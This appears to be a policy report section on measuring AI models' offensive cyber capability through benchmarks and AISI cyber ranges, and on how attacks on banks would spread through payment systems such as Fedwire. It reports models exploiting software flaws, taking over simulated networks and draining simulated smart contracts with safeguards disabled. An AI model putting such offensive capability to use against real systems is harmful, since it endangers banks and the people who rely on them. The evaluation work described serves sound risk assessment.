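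The score also depends heavily on the test settings. When Wang and colleagues turned the standard defences back on and repeated the successful attempts, Mythos Preview succeeded again on 45 of 157 flaws and GPT-5.5 on 21 of 120. But the original score also leaves out some successful attacks that would be just as useful to a criminal. Mythos Preview retrieved the token for 226 flaws, but in 69 cases it had used a different flaw from the one provided. The benchmark excludes those cases to compare models on the same problem.

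A model can score low for reasons other than lack of skill. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 7 flaws and the older Opus 4.6 on 15, partly because the newer model often decided early that a flaw was not exploitable and stopped. Extra time helped only some models. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after the second hour. When the testers restored OpenAI's usual safety filters, the filters blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5.

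A threshold written as a score on this benchmark would therefore have to specify the defences, the time limit, the number of attempts and the safeguards. Regulators would also have to decide which settings best represent the attackers they worry about. An organised criminal group could spend far more than two hours on an attack, but it would rarely find a bank with its standard defences switched off.

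ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives partial credit for intermediate steps towards exploiting 41 browser flaws. In July 2026, UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used it to test Kimi K3, a Chinese model that its developer planned to release for download. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model never reached the highest step, running its own code on the target. The most capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

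FrontierCyber is closer to real conditions. The security testing company Irregular gives a model current, off-the-shelf software or hardware and an objective, without planting a weakness or saying whether one exists. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, which OpenAI judged Critical in September, solved 86 of 226 challenges, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. GPT-6 Astra also found several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices.

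| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular assigned these levels by predicting how hard each challenge would be. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels do not match how difficult the challenges are for AI models. A threshold set at a named level of difficulty may therefore be unreliable.

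Two other results from Irregular are relevant to attacks on banks. GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against any fully hardened target. On a separate set of evasion tasks, it scored 52% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, although Astra had improved on almost everything else. If "evasion" has its usual security meaning of avoiding detection, the new model had gained little in one of the skills an intruder would need most in a monitored network.

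Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 match or exceed Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests. It also says that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests it reports, including ExploitGym and ExploitBench.

### Cyber ranges

AISI's ranges test whether a model can combine these skills. The table shows the results for three ranges. A run counts as solved only if the model completes the whole attack.

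| Range | What it simulates | Route planted by the testers? | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Corporate network with about 20 machines; 32 steps | Yes | Mythos Preview 3 of 10 (April 2026), later version 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 3 of 10; Kimi K3 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system; 7 steps | Yes | Mythos Preview, later version, 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Network of a company doing sensitive commercial research | No | GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11; GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; GPT-5.6 Sol none |

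The Last Ones is a 32-step range that begins when the attacker already has access to a network and ends when the attacker controls all of it. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Testers record how often each model solves the full range and how far it gets on average. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps in April. By the summer, the most capable US models averaged 28.5, and UK AISI and CAISI reported that the best two had solved the range in 6 and 7 of their 10 attempts. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average.

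The average gives every step equal weight, but the steps of an attack on a bank would not be equally damaging. An intruder might do no damage until the last step, or a great deal halfway through.

Ten attempts are also few, so the rise from 3 to 6 solves between the two versions of Mythos Preview could easily be chance. The stronger evidence of improvement is that the later version was the first model to solve Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a simulated attack on an industrial control system. The earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of that range, so AISI could not tell how it would have handled the industrial part.

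The Zero Energy range has no planted route. According to the abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it tests whether models can find their own way through a network that has had a security design review. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The range took five months to design and build, and AISI had expected it to remain difficult for some time.

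GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every completed run without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that an infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours.

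Twelve successes in twelve attempts is much better evidence than six in ten. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on the range were 78%, it would succeed in all 12 attempts only about one time in twenty, so the true rate is probably above 78%. But that rate applies to only one network, and attempts against a different network could all fail for the same reason.

### What the ranges leave out

The most important omission from these tests is people defending the network. The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive tools, and it does not penalize a model for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team watched for intruders or responded to them. AISI said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, and the Zero Energy results leave the same question open for the Astra models.

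A model that takes 15 hours to get through an unwatched network might be caught in the first hour at a large bank, or it might learn to avoid detection if being caught ended the run. Nobody can infer from these scores which would happen, because the tests did not penalize detection.

The networks are also small and unusually tidy. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, notes that Zero Energy has no cloud services, real users or accumulated old systems. This could make it easier or harder to attack than a real company's network, since there is less to search but also less to exploit. Large banks tend to have many old systems.

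Some features of Zero Energy clearly helped the models. A configuration error gave them access to internal services that AISI had meant to block at the start, so they began roughly where an intruder would be after gaining a foothold. AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation. It had also disabled the models' own cyber safeguards, as testers usually do when measuring ability, so the public versions would do less. AISI plans to test the two stages separately in the next version, with one starting point outside the network and one inside.

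Other choices in the test design held the models back. Thesis9 reports that AISI regards its results as a floor and expects that larger budgets, better supporting software or a person steering the model would improve them. Since some of the published limitations raise scores and others lower them, a regulator cannot correct a score simply by lowering it.

A more basic difficulty for a finance-based threshold is that none of these three ranges models a bank or a payment system. The goal in Zero Energy was administrative control of the research part of the network, and the run ended when the model gained it. A test of payment disruption would have to continue from about that point. It would need to record whether payments still went out by the end of the value date, whether the bank's records remained correct, and how long staff took to restore service. It would also need real or simulated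 staff, because a bank that notices an intrusion can isolate systems and switch to backup procedures.

### Tests with human attackers

Cyber ranges usually test a model working alone, but most thresholds that refer to uplift concern a person using a model. The randomised trial by Aguirre and colleagues measured this uplift directly. It gave AI tools to only some of the participants, so it accounts for what people could have done without AI, which other tests leave out. But such trials are slow and need many people.

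A model's score when working alone is some guide to how much it could help a novice. If a model without safeguards can complete an attack by itself, a novice who can start it and leave it running can complete the attack too. The score is a much weaker guide to how much the model could help an expert. An expert might have succeeded without the model, in which case the uplift is small even if the score is high, or might finish work that the model could not. Wang and colleagues warn that skilled attackers could turn a model's failed attempts into working exploits, and ExploitGym scores those attempts as zero. Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker on Zero Energy.

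### What the Mythos evidence showed

In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview to see whether it justified Anthropic's alarm. The group distinguished finding flaws from exploiting them, two skills that people often treat as one when discussing AI hacking.

The evidence on exploitation was strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some observers had thought the two models were equal, partly because they compared scores on nearly saturated tests and partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview.

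The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so they could secure their own software. In 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record rose to 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and companies that suddenly spend far more on looking for flaws will find more, even with the tools they already had.

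Curl, a widely used data-transfer program, offers a partial check because its maintainers had reportedly already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. A result from one heavily audited program is not conclusive, but it fits Epoch AI's view that older models were already good at finding flaws and that Mythos's advantage lay more in judging which flaws were real and serious.

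Epoch AI nevertheless concluded that the alarm was more than hype. It argued that if such models became widely available, companies would have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks. That is a judgement about how the balance between attackers and defenders would change. The index does not measure that change or estimate the damage from those attacks. A seven-month lead on the trend could increase harm much more if banks take months to fix flaws than if they take days.

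### Tests scored in money

Some testers attach a financial value to a model's success. Anthropic's SCONE-bench contains 405 smart contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. A smart contract is a blockchain program that can hold money and pay it out according to its code. The model receives a contract's code and has to find and exploit a flaw in it. Its score is the amount of simulated money it steals. Mythos Preview exploited every flaw Anthropic tested it on.

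A score in dollars is better suited to measuring harm than skill, because it depends on how much money each contract happened to hold. If the same flaw appears in one contract with $1,000 and another with $10 million, exploiting the second takes no more skill but adds 10,000 times as much to the score. This may be why Epoch AI used the share of contracts exploited, and not the money, when it added SCONE-bench to its index of capability.

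Bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, are another kind of price. BountyBench, one of the smaller benchmarks in Wang and colleagues' comparison, uses tasks based on them. A bounty shows what a company will pay to learn about a flaw before anyone exploits it. The amount depends on the company's budget and on how many people are looking for flaws, as well as on the possible damage. A small software firm might offer a few hundred dollars for a flaw in a product that dozens of banks rely on.

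The damage from a payment disruption is hard to price. When a thief empties a smart contract, the loss is roughly the amount taken, but when an attack delays a payment, the money still exists and usually arrives later. Suppose Bank A's computers fail and the $8 billion that Alpha owes Beta arrives a day late. At an annual interest rate of 4%, the delay costs Beta about $900,000 in interest. Counting the whole $8 billion as damage would greatly overstate the loss, but $900,000 could be far too low if Bank B had been relying on the money to make its own payments that afternoon.

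An attacker could also disrupt payments without stealing anything, for instance by corrupting a bank's records. That attack would score zero on a test that measures the amount of money stolen.

SCONE-bench shows that a test can score consequences as well as skill. The money is inside the program under attack, so the simulation contains the whole loss. To score a payment disruption this way, a tester would also have to simulate the other banks, because much of the loss depends on how they respond.

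## How models of payment networks trace the spread of a cyberattack

Economists at the Federal Reserve and the Bank of Canada have simulated how a cyberattack on one bank would affect others. They assume the attack has stopped the bank from sending payments, and use records of real payments to work out which other banks would run short of money. In the best-known US model, an attack on one of the five most active banks leaves many others with unusually low reserves by the end of the day. Together, those other banks hold 38% of bank assets on average. None of these models estimates how likely the attack is, so they could help estimate the severity in a financial risk threshold, but not the likelihood.

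### The Fedwire model, step by step

*Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020) builds the US model from Fedwire payments and banks' end-of-day reserve balances in 2018. Each scenario specifies which institutions the attack hits, how the other institutions react, and what counts as being impaired. In the baseline scenario, the attack stops one of the five most active banks from sending any payments for a full day, and all the other banks keep paying as usual.

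The attacked bank can still receive money, because a Fedwire payment needs nothing from the recipient's computers. It therefore takes in reserves all day and sends none out, becoming what Eisenbach and colleagues call a "liquidity black hole".

For each day of 2018, they removed the payments that the attacked bank had really sent. They then recalculated every other bank's end-of-day reserves without that money and compared the result with a threshold:

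threshold = average reserves − 2 × standard deviation of reserves

The average and the standard deviation both use the bank's end-of-day balances from the previous 30 days. The standard deviation measures how much the balance usually varies. A bank counts as impaired if its recalculated balance falls below the threshold.

Suppose Bank B's reserves have averaged $50 billion, with a standard deviation of $3 billion. Its threshold is $44 billion. On the day being modeled, it actually finished with $49 billion, including the $8 billion that Bank A sent for Alpha. Without that payment it would have finished with $41 billion, so the model counts it as impaired.

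Bank B would still have $41 billion in its account and could go on making payments, and the rule does not imply that it is close to failing. If its balance were steadier, with a standard deviation of only $0.5 billion, it would count as impaired at anything below $49 billion. Eisenbach and colleagues chose the rule because they could not observe the balance at which each bank would consider itself in trouble. They found that banks, weighted by size, usually stay within about half a standard deviation of their average. A fall of two standard deviations is therefore unusual, but it is less clear how much it would disrupt a bank's business.

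### How far the shortage spreads

In the baseline scenario, about 6% of institutions become impaired on average, but they hold about 38% of bank assets, not counting the attacked bank. Their share of assets is so large because the biggest banks mostly pay one another, so when one stops sending payments, the largest shortfalls tend to be at other very large banks. According to Money and Banking, the top five of some 6,500 institutions sent close to half of all Fedwire payments in 2018, or around $1.4 trillion a day.

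The 38% comes from the May 2021 revision of the working paper, while the 2022 journal version gives 31%. That difference is small compared with the variation within the results. In the working paper, the average share of assets impaired ranges from 22% to 55% depending on which of the five banks the attack hits, and it also varies considerably from day to day. Eisenbach and colleagues also find that a well-informed attacker could do more damage than these averages reflect. It seems safest to read the result as roughly a third of the sector, with a wide margin either way.

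The calculation covers institutions with published asset figures, which account for about half of Fedwire's participants and three quarters of its payments. Leaving out the rest probably lowers the estimate a little, since some of them would run short of funds too.

The data are now old, but the balance between payments and reserves has not changed much. In 2018, Fedwire moved about $2.8 trillion a day while banks held around $2 trillion in reserves, a ratio of about 1.4. More recent figures are $4.5 trillion in daily payments and $3 trillion in reserves, a ratio of 1.5.

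### When other banks stop paying

Banks might not keep sending payments as usual if a large expected payment failed to arrive. In a second version of the scenario, which Eisenbach and colleagues call a cascade, each bank watches the difference between what it has sent and what it has received so far that day. If the gap grows larger than it ever did in 2018, the bank sends nothing more until the next day. Its counterparties then receive less, and some may stop sending payments too.

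This hoarding raises the attack's impact, measured by the number of impaired banks, by only about 1%, because a bank that stops paying keeps its own reserves up while it drains another bank's. The effect on payments is larger. Between 5% and 35% of the day's payment value does not settle, counting both the attacked bank's payments and those that the hoarding banks withhold.

This is "more than 2.5 times daily GDP", as the working paper's abstract puts it, but about 7% of a normal day's traffic on Fedwire, which carries far more than payments for goods and services. US GDP in 2018 comes to about $80 billion for each day that Fedwire was open, and the system ordinarily moved around 35 times that amount daily.

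Most of the missing payments in the cascade are transfers between financial institutions, such as interbank loans, rather than transfers on behalf of customers. Eisenbach and colleagues suggest that banks might find it easier to handle a few very large transfers through backup systems, or to net them against each other, but that one interbank loan may support many ordinary transactions that the data do not show.

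### Shared providers and longer outages

The same method can simulate an attack on a technology service provider, an outside firm that runs software or systems for many banks. Eisenbach and colleagues used regulators' lists of these firms' customers and chose a provider that serves several large and medium-sized banks. They assumed that an attack on the provider would stop all those banks from sending payments. On average, banks holding 60% of assets became impaired. That figure seems to include the provider's own customers, whereas the 38% for an attack on a single bank leaves out the attacked bank, so the difference between the two may overstate how much more damage an attack on a shared provider does.

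An attack can also disable a system that reduces the reserves banks need. Some large payment and currency systems settle only net amounts through Fedwire. If one of them failed and its members tried to send the gross amounts through Fedwire instead, they would need to make extra payments worth two to three times their daily reserves. Unlike in the baseline scenario, where payments go missing, every bank's computers would still work, but the banks would have far more to pay with the same reserves.

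The shortage grows the longer the attacked bank stays offline. The share of assets at impaired banks rises from more than 30% on the first day to almost 60% by the fifth. Eisenbach and colleagues also calculate a liquidity shortfall, the amount needed to bring every impaired bank back to its threshold. It averages $122 billion after one day and $1 trillion after five. By then, 37% of institutions would have a negative balance if nobody stepped in.

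The five-day figure assumes that the other banks keep paying the attacked bank as usual, which becomes harder to believe each day. In practice, they would surely notice by the second morning that it was sending nothing back. Customers would start to redirect their payments, and regulators would intervene. Eisenbach and colleagues accept that behaviour would probably change, and present the exercise mainly as a guide to how much emergency money the system might need. The $1 trillion figure is useful to a central bank for that purpose, but much less useful as a forecast of damage.

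### Why a missing payment is not a loss of the same size

Most of the missing payments in these models are delayed, like Alpha's late $8 billion, and a delay usually costs far less than the payment itself. Adding up missing payments can also count the same money several times. Suppose Bank A owes Bank B $1 billion. Bank B plans to use the money to pay Bank C, which plans to use it to pay Bank D. If Bank A cannot pay, all three payments fail, for a total of $3 billion. But a $1 billion overnight loan to Bank B would let the second and third payments go through. At an annual interest rate of 4%, the loan would cost about $110,000, and Bank B could repay it when Bank A recovered.

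But if nobody lends to Bank B, Bank D may miss a deadline of its own, and one of Bank D's customers may lose a house purchase or fail to pay staff. These losses depend on what each payment was for. Eisenbach and colleagues could not see that, so their model cannot measure how much of the disruption would reach households and businesses.

The $122 billion shortfall is the amount needed to restore banks' usual cushions. If Bank B's case is typical, most of it would go to banks that still had positive balances on the first day. A central bank that lent this amount against good collateral would expect to be repaid.

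Eisenbach and colleagues consider a case in which the shortfall becomes a true loss. If an attack destroyed a bank's records for good, its counterparties might never receive the payments it should have made. At the 95th percentile of impaired banks, the loss would then equal 5% of risk-weighted assets, or 37% of tier 1 capital, the main cushion of shareholders' money against losses. A bank could survive that, but it would be badly weakened. This case is far too pessimistic for most attacks on availability, where the records survive and the systems come back.

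The distinction matters for any threshold set in dollars. Under a rule that treats $1 billion of damage as catastrophic, an outage of a few hours at one large bank would exceed that amount many times over if delayed payments counted as damage, but might fall far short of it if only final losses counted.

### The Canadian version

Kosse and Lu (2022), in *Transmission of Cyber Risk Through the Canadian Wholesale Payments System*, applied the idea to Canada's large-value system. Their simulator reproduced the system's own rules, so they could identify payments that failed because a bank had reached its limit. The US baseline only shows which banks end the day with less money than usual.

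The study took payments from 2019, deleted those that an attacked bank would have sent during the attack, and ran the rest through the simulator. It then divided the missing payments into three groups. The initial impact is the payments the attacked bank failed to send. The reciprocal impact is the payments other banks could no longer send back to it. The spillover impact is the payments the other banks could no longer send to each other, which is closest to contagion in the ordinary sense.

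A three-hour attack on one bank stopped between 5% and 10% of the day's payment value on average. In the worst case, it stopped 25%, and seven other banks had problems within an hour. But of the three groups, this one had the largest initial impact and the smallest spillover, so most of the disruption stayed with the attacked bank and the banks it paid directly. The working paper's abstract says that an attack "can quickly become systemic". The abstract of the journal version, Kosse and Lu's *Transmission of cyber risk through the Canadian wholesale payment system*, says that this can happen "in some cases", which fits the results better.

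The most encouraging result came when Kosse and Lu reran the simulations assuming that the attacked bank could still send its largest payments, for instance by entering them manually. When it could send every payment above C$100 million, half as many banks faced a shortage after a three-hour attack. A fairly simple contingency plan can therefore affect the outcome as much as a considerable change in the attack.

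The system's design also affected how far an attack spread. The Canadian system handled payments in two streams. In one, each bank had a single limit on how far its payments could exceed its receipts. The other also had limits between each pair of banks. When an attacked bank stopped paying, these paired limits soon prevented other banks from sending it more money, which left more for payments among the rest. The stream without paired limits had relatively more spillover. In September 2021, Canada replaced the whole system with Lynx, which has no paired limits and uses real-time gross settlement. Kosse and Lu suggest that attacks on Lynx might resemble those on the first stream, but say the work would need to be repeated with new data.

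These percentages cannot be compared with the American ones, because the Canadian 5% to 10% is a share of payments that fail, while the US 38% is a share of bank assets at institutions with unusually low balances. The Canadian figure may also overstate the final disruption, because Kosse and Lu assumed that banks would not resubmit rejected payments or find extra funds to cover them. Many of those payments would probably have gone through later the same day.

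### Cyber runs

The payment models trace the effects of payments that banks fail to send, but a cyberattack could also lead depositors to withdraw their money. In *Cyber Runs*, Duffie and Younger (2019) call it a "cyber run" when an attack on a bank's deposits causes large institutional depositors, at that bank and at others, to withdraw quickly enough to threaten the banks' liquidity or the payment system.

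Depositors in a cyber run fear being locked out of their accounts, rather than the insolvency they fear in an ordinary run. A company that needs its deposit to pay wages on Friday has good reason to move the money even if it is certain the bank is sound. News of an attack on one bank may also persuade depositors that others are under attack, and once enough of them expect withdrawals, each has reason to withdraw first. Eisenbach and colleagues point out that if the attack has frozen the bank's payments, nobody can get money out, so depositors have less to gain from rushing. But the same depositors might then run from the parts of the bank that still work.

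Duffie and Younger tested whether twelve of the largest US financial institutions could survive a run on their wholesale deposits, which come from companies and financial institutions. Using data from the third quarter of 2018, they treated all $2.8 trillion of these deposits as at risk of withdrawal. The firms held liquid assets worth 78% of the deposits. Reserves, which could be used the same day, covered about 25% of the deposits. The other liquid assets were mainly government bonds and mortgage securities, which take longer to turn into cash.

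They then followed an average large bank through three runs lasting 30 days each, with the heaviest withdrawals at the start.

| Run | Share of wholesale deposits withdrawn | Result for the average large bank |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario behind existing liquidity rules | 24% | Ample liquidity |
| Adverse cyber run | 50% | Ample liquidity |
| Severe cyber run | 75% | Moderate shortfalls, which it could cover by borrowing against its bonds |

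Duffie and Younger conclude that the banks could survive even a relatively extreme cyber run, especially since the Federal Reserve would lend to them. They call their assumptions crude, and nobody has seen a cyber run on this scale, so there is no direct evidence of how fast depositors would leave. The main risk to their conclusion is that lenders who normally accept bonds as security might also refuse to deal with an attacked bank, fearing it could not return their cash on time.

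Payments could stall even if the banks survived. Withdrawals use up the reserves that banks need to pay each other during the day, and companies might hesitate to send money through any large bank until they knew which ones the attack had reached. Depositors could move to money market funds, which hold safe short-term debt, but these funds have no direct access to Fedwire or to the central bank's daytime credit, and could not easily take over a bank's payroll and settlement work. A cyberattack could therefore badly damage the economy without causing any bank to fail, and a threshold based only on bank failures would exclude such an attack.

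Duffie and Younger propose an "emergency payment node", a standby bank whose only function would be to process payments among important non-bank financial firms while the usual routes were out of action.

### How financial conditions change the result

The harm from an attack also depends on the state of the markets, even when the attacker's skill and the bank's defences are unchanged. *When It Rains, It Pours* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2025) reran the Fedwire model on data from 2020 to see how the market turmoil at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic would have affected the results. At the peak in early March, an attack on one of the top five banks would have impaired banks responsible for about 60% of payments, compared with an average of around 40% over the year, making the impact about 50% greater.

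When markets are volatile, trading increases, and so do the payments needed to settle the trades. In more than two decades of data, a 10-point rise in the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility, was associated with about $70 billion more in Fedwire payments a day. In March 2020, the largest banks handled a greater share of payments than usual, and some payments went out later, a sign that banks were holding on to their reserves.

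| Period | Liquidity shortfall after one day | After five days |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 average | $122 billion | $1 trillion |
| 2020 average | $120 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| March 2020 | $164 billion | Almost $1.5 trillion |

The two studies define impairment slightly differently. The original rule lowers the threshold as the standard deviation of a bank's balances rises. During the turmoil, the top five banks' daily balances became about four times as variable, so the rule would have made these banks look more resilient just as they were having trouble managing their reserves. The 2025 article instead takes each bank's normal variation from just before the turmoil, as a proportion of its average balance, and applies this proportion throughout. It also weights banks by payments instead of assets, which gives more weight to US branches of foreign banks, though Eisenbach and colleagues report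 that weighting by assets produces similar results.

The impact on large banks fell sharply later in March, after the Federal Reserve lent heavily and bought large quantities of bonds to calm the markets. The purchases also added large reserves to banks' accounts, so banks could have coped better with a missing payment. The extra money would not have repaired an attacked bank's computers or helped it identify which of its records were correct.

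If AI thresholds were set by expected financial disruption, changes in market conditions could put an AI model under the limit in January and over it in March, even if the model hadn't changed. A regulator could avoid this by using the same market conditions for every assessment, as bank stress tests do. It would then have to decide whether those conditions should be normal or bad, and that choice alone could change the estimate by half.

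### What the models assume and leave out

All of these models start after the hardest part of the attack. Eisenbach and colleagues assume that someone has already got into a well-defended bank and stopped every outgoing payment, and they state in their 2025 article that they do not consider the probability of an attack. Past incidents offer little help in estimating that probability. The New York Fed's *Navigating the Complex Landscape of Cyber Risk to Financial Stability* (2026) reports from a conference in April that catastrophic losses at single firms remain rare, though speakers warned that a good record so far does not rule out a large loss in future.

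A complete stop is also an extreme assumption, because large banks have continuity plans and Fedwire can process some priority payments for a bank whose systems are down. Any payments that get through would reduce the spread, as the Canadian results show. The length of the outage is an assumption too, although it strongly affects the results and depends largely on how quickly the bank can meet its recovery targets.

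The main calculations leave out central bank action and most of the sensible steps that other banks might take. In the cascade scenario, banks can hoard but not borrow. Kotidis and Schreft (2022) found in *Cyberattacks and Financial Stability* that when attackers disabled a real service provider, other banks drew on reserves or borrowed, which stopped the shortage from spreading further. The 2025 article notes that emergency lending may fall short in a long outage, because banks could need to borrow more than their collateral allows.

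Other omissions bias the estimates downward. The baseline leaves out panic, depositor runs and trouble in other markets. It treats availability and integrity attacks alike, as a halt to the bank's payments, so it omits the work of reconciling false records afterwards. There is no simple way to add up the omissions and learn whether the published figures are too high or too low overall. They are probably too high for a short outage at a well-prepared bank, but could be much too low for corrupted records at several banks at once.

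The newest work from the New York Fed tries to bring the attacker back in. Baker and Lee (2026), in *Systemic Cyber Risk*, propose a quarterly index of the US financial system's cyber vulnerability, covering about 5,000 financial and technology firms:

vulnerability = A × Σ (T*ᵢ* × F*ᵢ*)

A is the activity of attackers across the economy. For each firm *i*, T is the weakness of its defences and F is its importance to the financial system. One version of F comes from payment scenarios like those in the Fedwire model. Because the index multiplies T by F, a firm adds little to it if hardly anyone depends on the firm or if its defences are excellent.

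This is closer to what a finance-based threshold would need, because one formula includes attackers, defences and financial consequences. But an index can show that vulnerability has risen since last quarter without giving the chance of a missed settlement. Baker and Lee also estimate A from past incidents and other signs of attackers' activity, which they found rises with geopolitical tension and the worldwide frequency of ransomware. A new AI model would affect that estimate only after attackers began using it, but a developer has to decide on safeguards before then.

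## What real payment disruptions have shown

Real disruptions have so far done much less damage than the simulations suggest an attack could do. Banks whose systems failed made payments by slower methods, banks that ran short of cash borrowed or used their reserves, and operators kept payment systems open late. None of the disruptions described here became a systemic event. But the attacks hit institutions that handle a small share of payments, and the failures that stopped a whole payment system were accidents. These cases are therefore better evidence of how banks cope with moderate disruption than of how likely a severe one is.

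### An attack on a service provider

The most detailed evidence comes from an attack that forced a technology service provider offline for several days. *The Propagation of Cyberattacks Through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2023) measures its effects with confidential data, including the provider's customer list, individual Fedwire payments and banks' end-of-day reserves. To protect confidentiality, the paper does not name the provider or give the attack's date or nature.

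When the provider discovered the attack, it disconnected the affected servers. More than 50 customers, mostly banks, lost their usual automated connection to Fedwire. They could still receive payments, and could send them through a website or by phoning the Federal Reserve, which usually accepted no more than three payments per call. Staff needed advance authorisation and had to prove their identity. Customers could not realistically switch providers, because the providers' systems are incompatible and switching is slow and expensive.

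These customers' payments might have fallen that week for ordinary reasons, so Kotidis and Schreft compared them with payments by banks that did not rely on the provider. For each pair of sending and receiving banks, they calculated how payments had changed from the same weekday a week earlier. They then estimated the attack's effect as the difference in this change between customers and non-customers paying the same recipient on the same day.

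| Period | Fall in number of payments sent | Fall in value |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 33% | 46% |
| Middle days, on average | 13% | 20% |
| Last day | 11% | 18% |

Part of the improvement came from the provider's own recovery. On the last day, payment value was again down 46% among customers still without service. Kotidis and Schreft estimate that restoring service to the other customers reduced that day's disruption by 62%.

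The provider's customers normally sent about 0.7% of the value of all Fedwire payments, so the share disrupted on the first day was

0.7% × 46% ≈ 0.32%

If none of the customers had found another way to pay, their payments would have fallen by 100% and the disrupted share would have been the full 0.7%. By this calculation, continuity plans (arrangements for working without the usual systems) cut the disruption by a little more than half. The abstract of the *Journal of Finance* version, Kotidis and Schreft (2025), also says "more than half".

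That figure may overstate how much the continuity plans helped. The customers' total payments on the first day were 72% lower by value than a week earlier, and 81% lower by number. These totals include changes that would have happened without the attack, but they count every dollar equally, whereas the estimates in the table average over pairs of banks. With a 72% fall, the disrupted share would be about 0.5%, and the continuity plans would have prevented just over a quarter of the possible disruption. Either way, more than 99% of Fedwire payments by value were unaffected.

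It is also unclear which banks coped best. In the 2023 draft, a bank's size made almost no difference to how much its payments fell, but according to the abstract of the 2025 version, large banks performed better.

Extra time helped banks send their largest payments. Fedwire normally finishes settling at 6:30 pm, but the Federal Reserve extended the deadline, usually by 15 minutes at a time. The provider's customers sent 13% of their first-day payments by value after 6:30 pm. Without those evening payments, the value of their payments would have fallen by 51% instead of 46%, while the number would have fallen by the same amount. The banks were sending their biggest payments first, which kept more money moving even though many smaller payments had to wait. Some banks might have paid earlier if they hadn't known Fedwire would stay open, so these figures could overstate the benefit.

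### How the shortage spread

The attack then affected banks that didn't use the provider, because the provider's customers were sending them less money than usual. Kotidis and Schreft measured each bank's exposure as the share of its incoming payments that normally came from those customers. About 60% of receiving banks had some exposure, averaging 15%. On the first day, each extra percentage point of exposure was associated with a 0.7% fall in incoming payments, which implies that a bank with average exposure lost roughly a tenth of its usual receipts. The effect halved over the following days and had largely gone by the last day.

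How the exposed banks made up the shortage depended on their size:

- **Small banks** became more likely to borrow from the discount window, through which the Federal Reserve lends to banks against collateral, especially if they had low reserves.
- **Medium-sized banks** borrowed more in the federal funds market, where institutions lend reserves to one another.
- **The largest banks** tended to use their own reserves.

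Central bank lending seems to have played a modest part. Among small banks with low reserves that did not use the federal funds market, each extra 1% of exposure raised the probability of discount window borrowing by only 0.04%. Across all exposed banks, Kotidis and Schreft found no evidence of extra borrowing from the window. The lending still mattered to the banks that used it, and its availability may have made others less anxious about paying.

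A third round would require the exposed banks to cut their own payments in turn. They did so during normal hours on the first day. When evening payments are included, the fall is about the same size but just misses statistical significance, and it does not appear on later days. Kotidis and Schreft conclude that there was no third round, but the first-day figures are also compatible with a small, brief one.

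This episode supports the mechanism in the Fedwire simulation. During the attack, the reserves of the provider's customers rose 16% relative to other banks' reserves, because the customers kept receiving money but had trouble sending it. The episode does not test the scale of the simulation, which completely stops one of the five most active banks. Ten banks send 60% of all Fedwire payments, and the very largest US banks did not use this provider.

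### Ransomware at ION, ICBC and EquiLend

Three other attacks used ransomware, software that typically locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In January 2023, an attack on ION, whose software processes derivatives trades, affected 42 of the company's clients. Insurance Journal's *The Hack That Upended Derivatives Trading Spurs Calls for Action* (2023) reports that firms that normally clear hundreds of billions of dollars in trades a day had to process them by hand.

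Much of the lasting damage was to information. The US derivatives regulator, the CFTC (2023), said the incident was affecting some clearing members' ability to report to it. More than a month later, the regulator was still catching up with delays to an important weekly report, according to Insurance Journal. Regulators and traders rely on such data to see who is taking large risks, but a measure that counted only late payments would miss this kind of harm.

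In November 2023, ransomware hit the US brokerage of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), which settled trades in US government bonds for other firms. Some trades failed to clear, and traders sent their business elsewhere. Fortune (2023) reports that a messenger carried the brokerage's settlement data on a USB drive. The NZ Herald reports that BNY, the brokerage's settlement bank, asked for several extensions of Fedwire's hours and disconnected the brokerage from BNY's platform.

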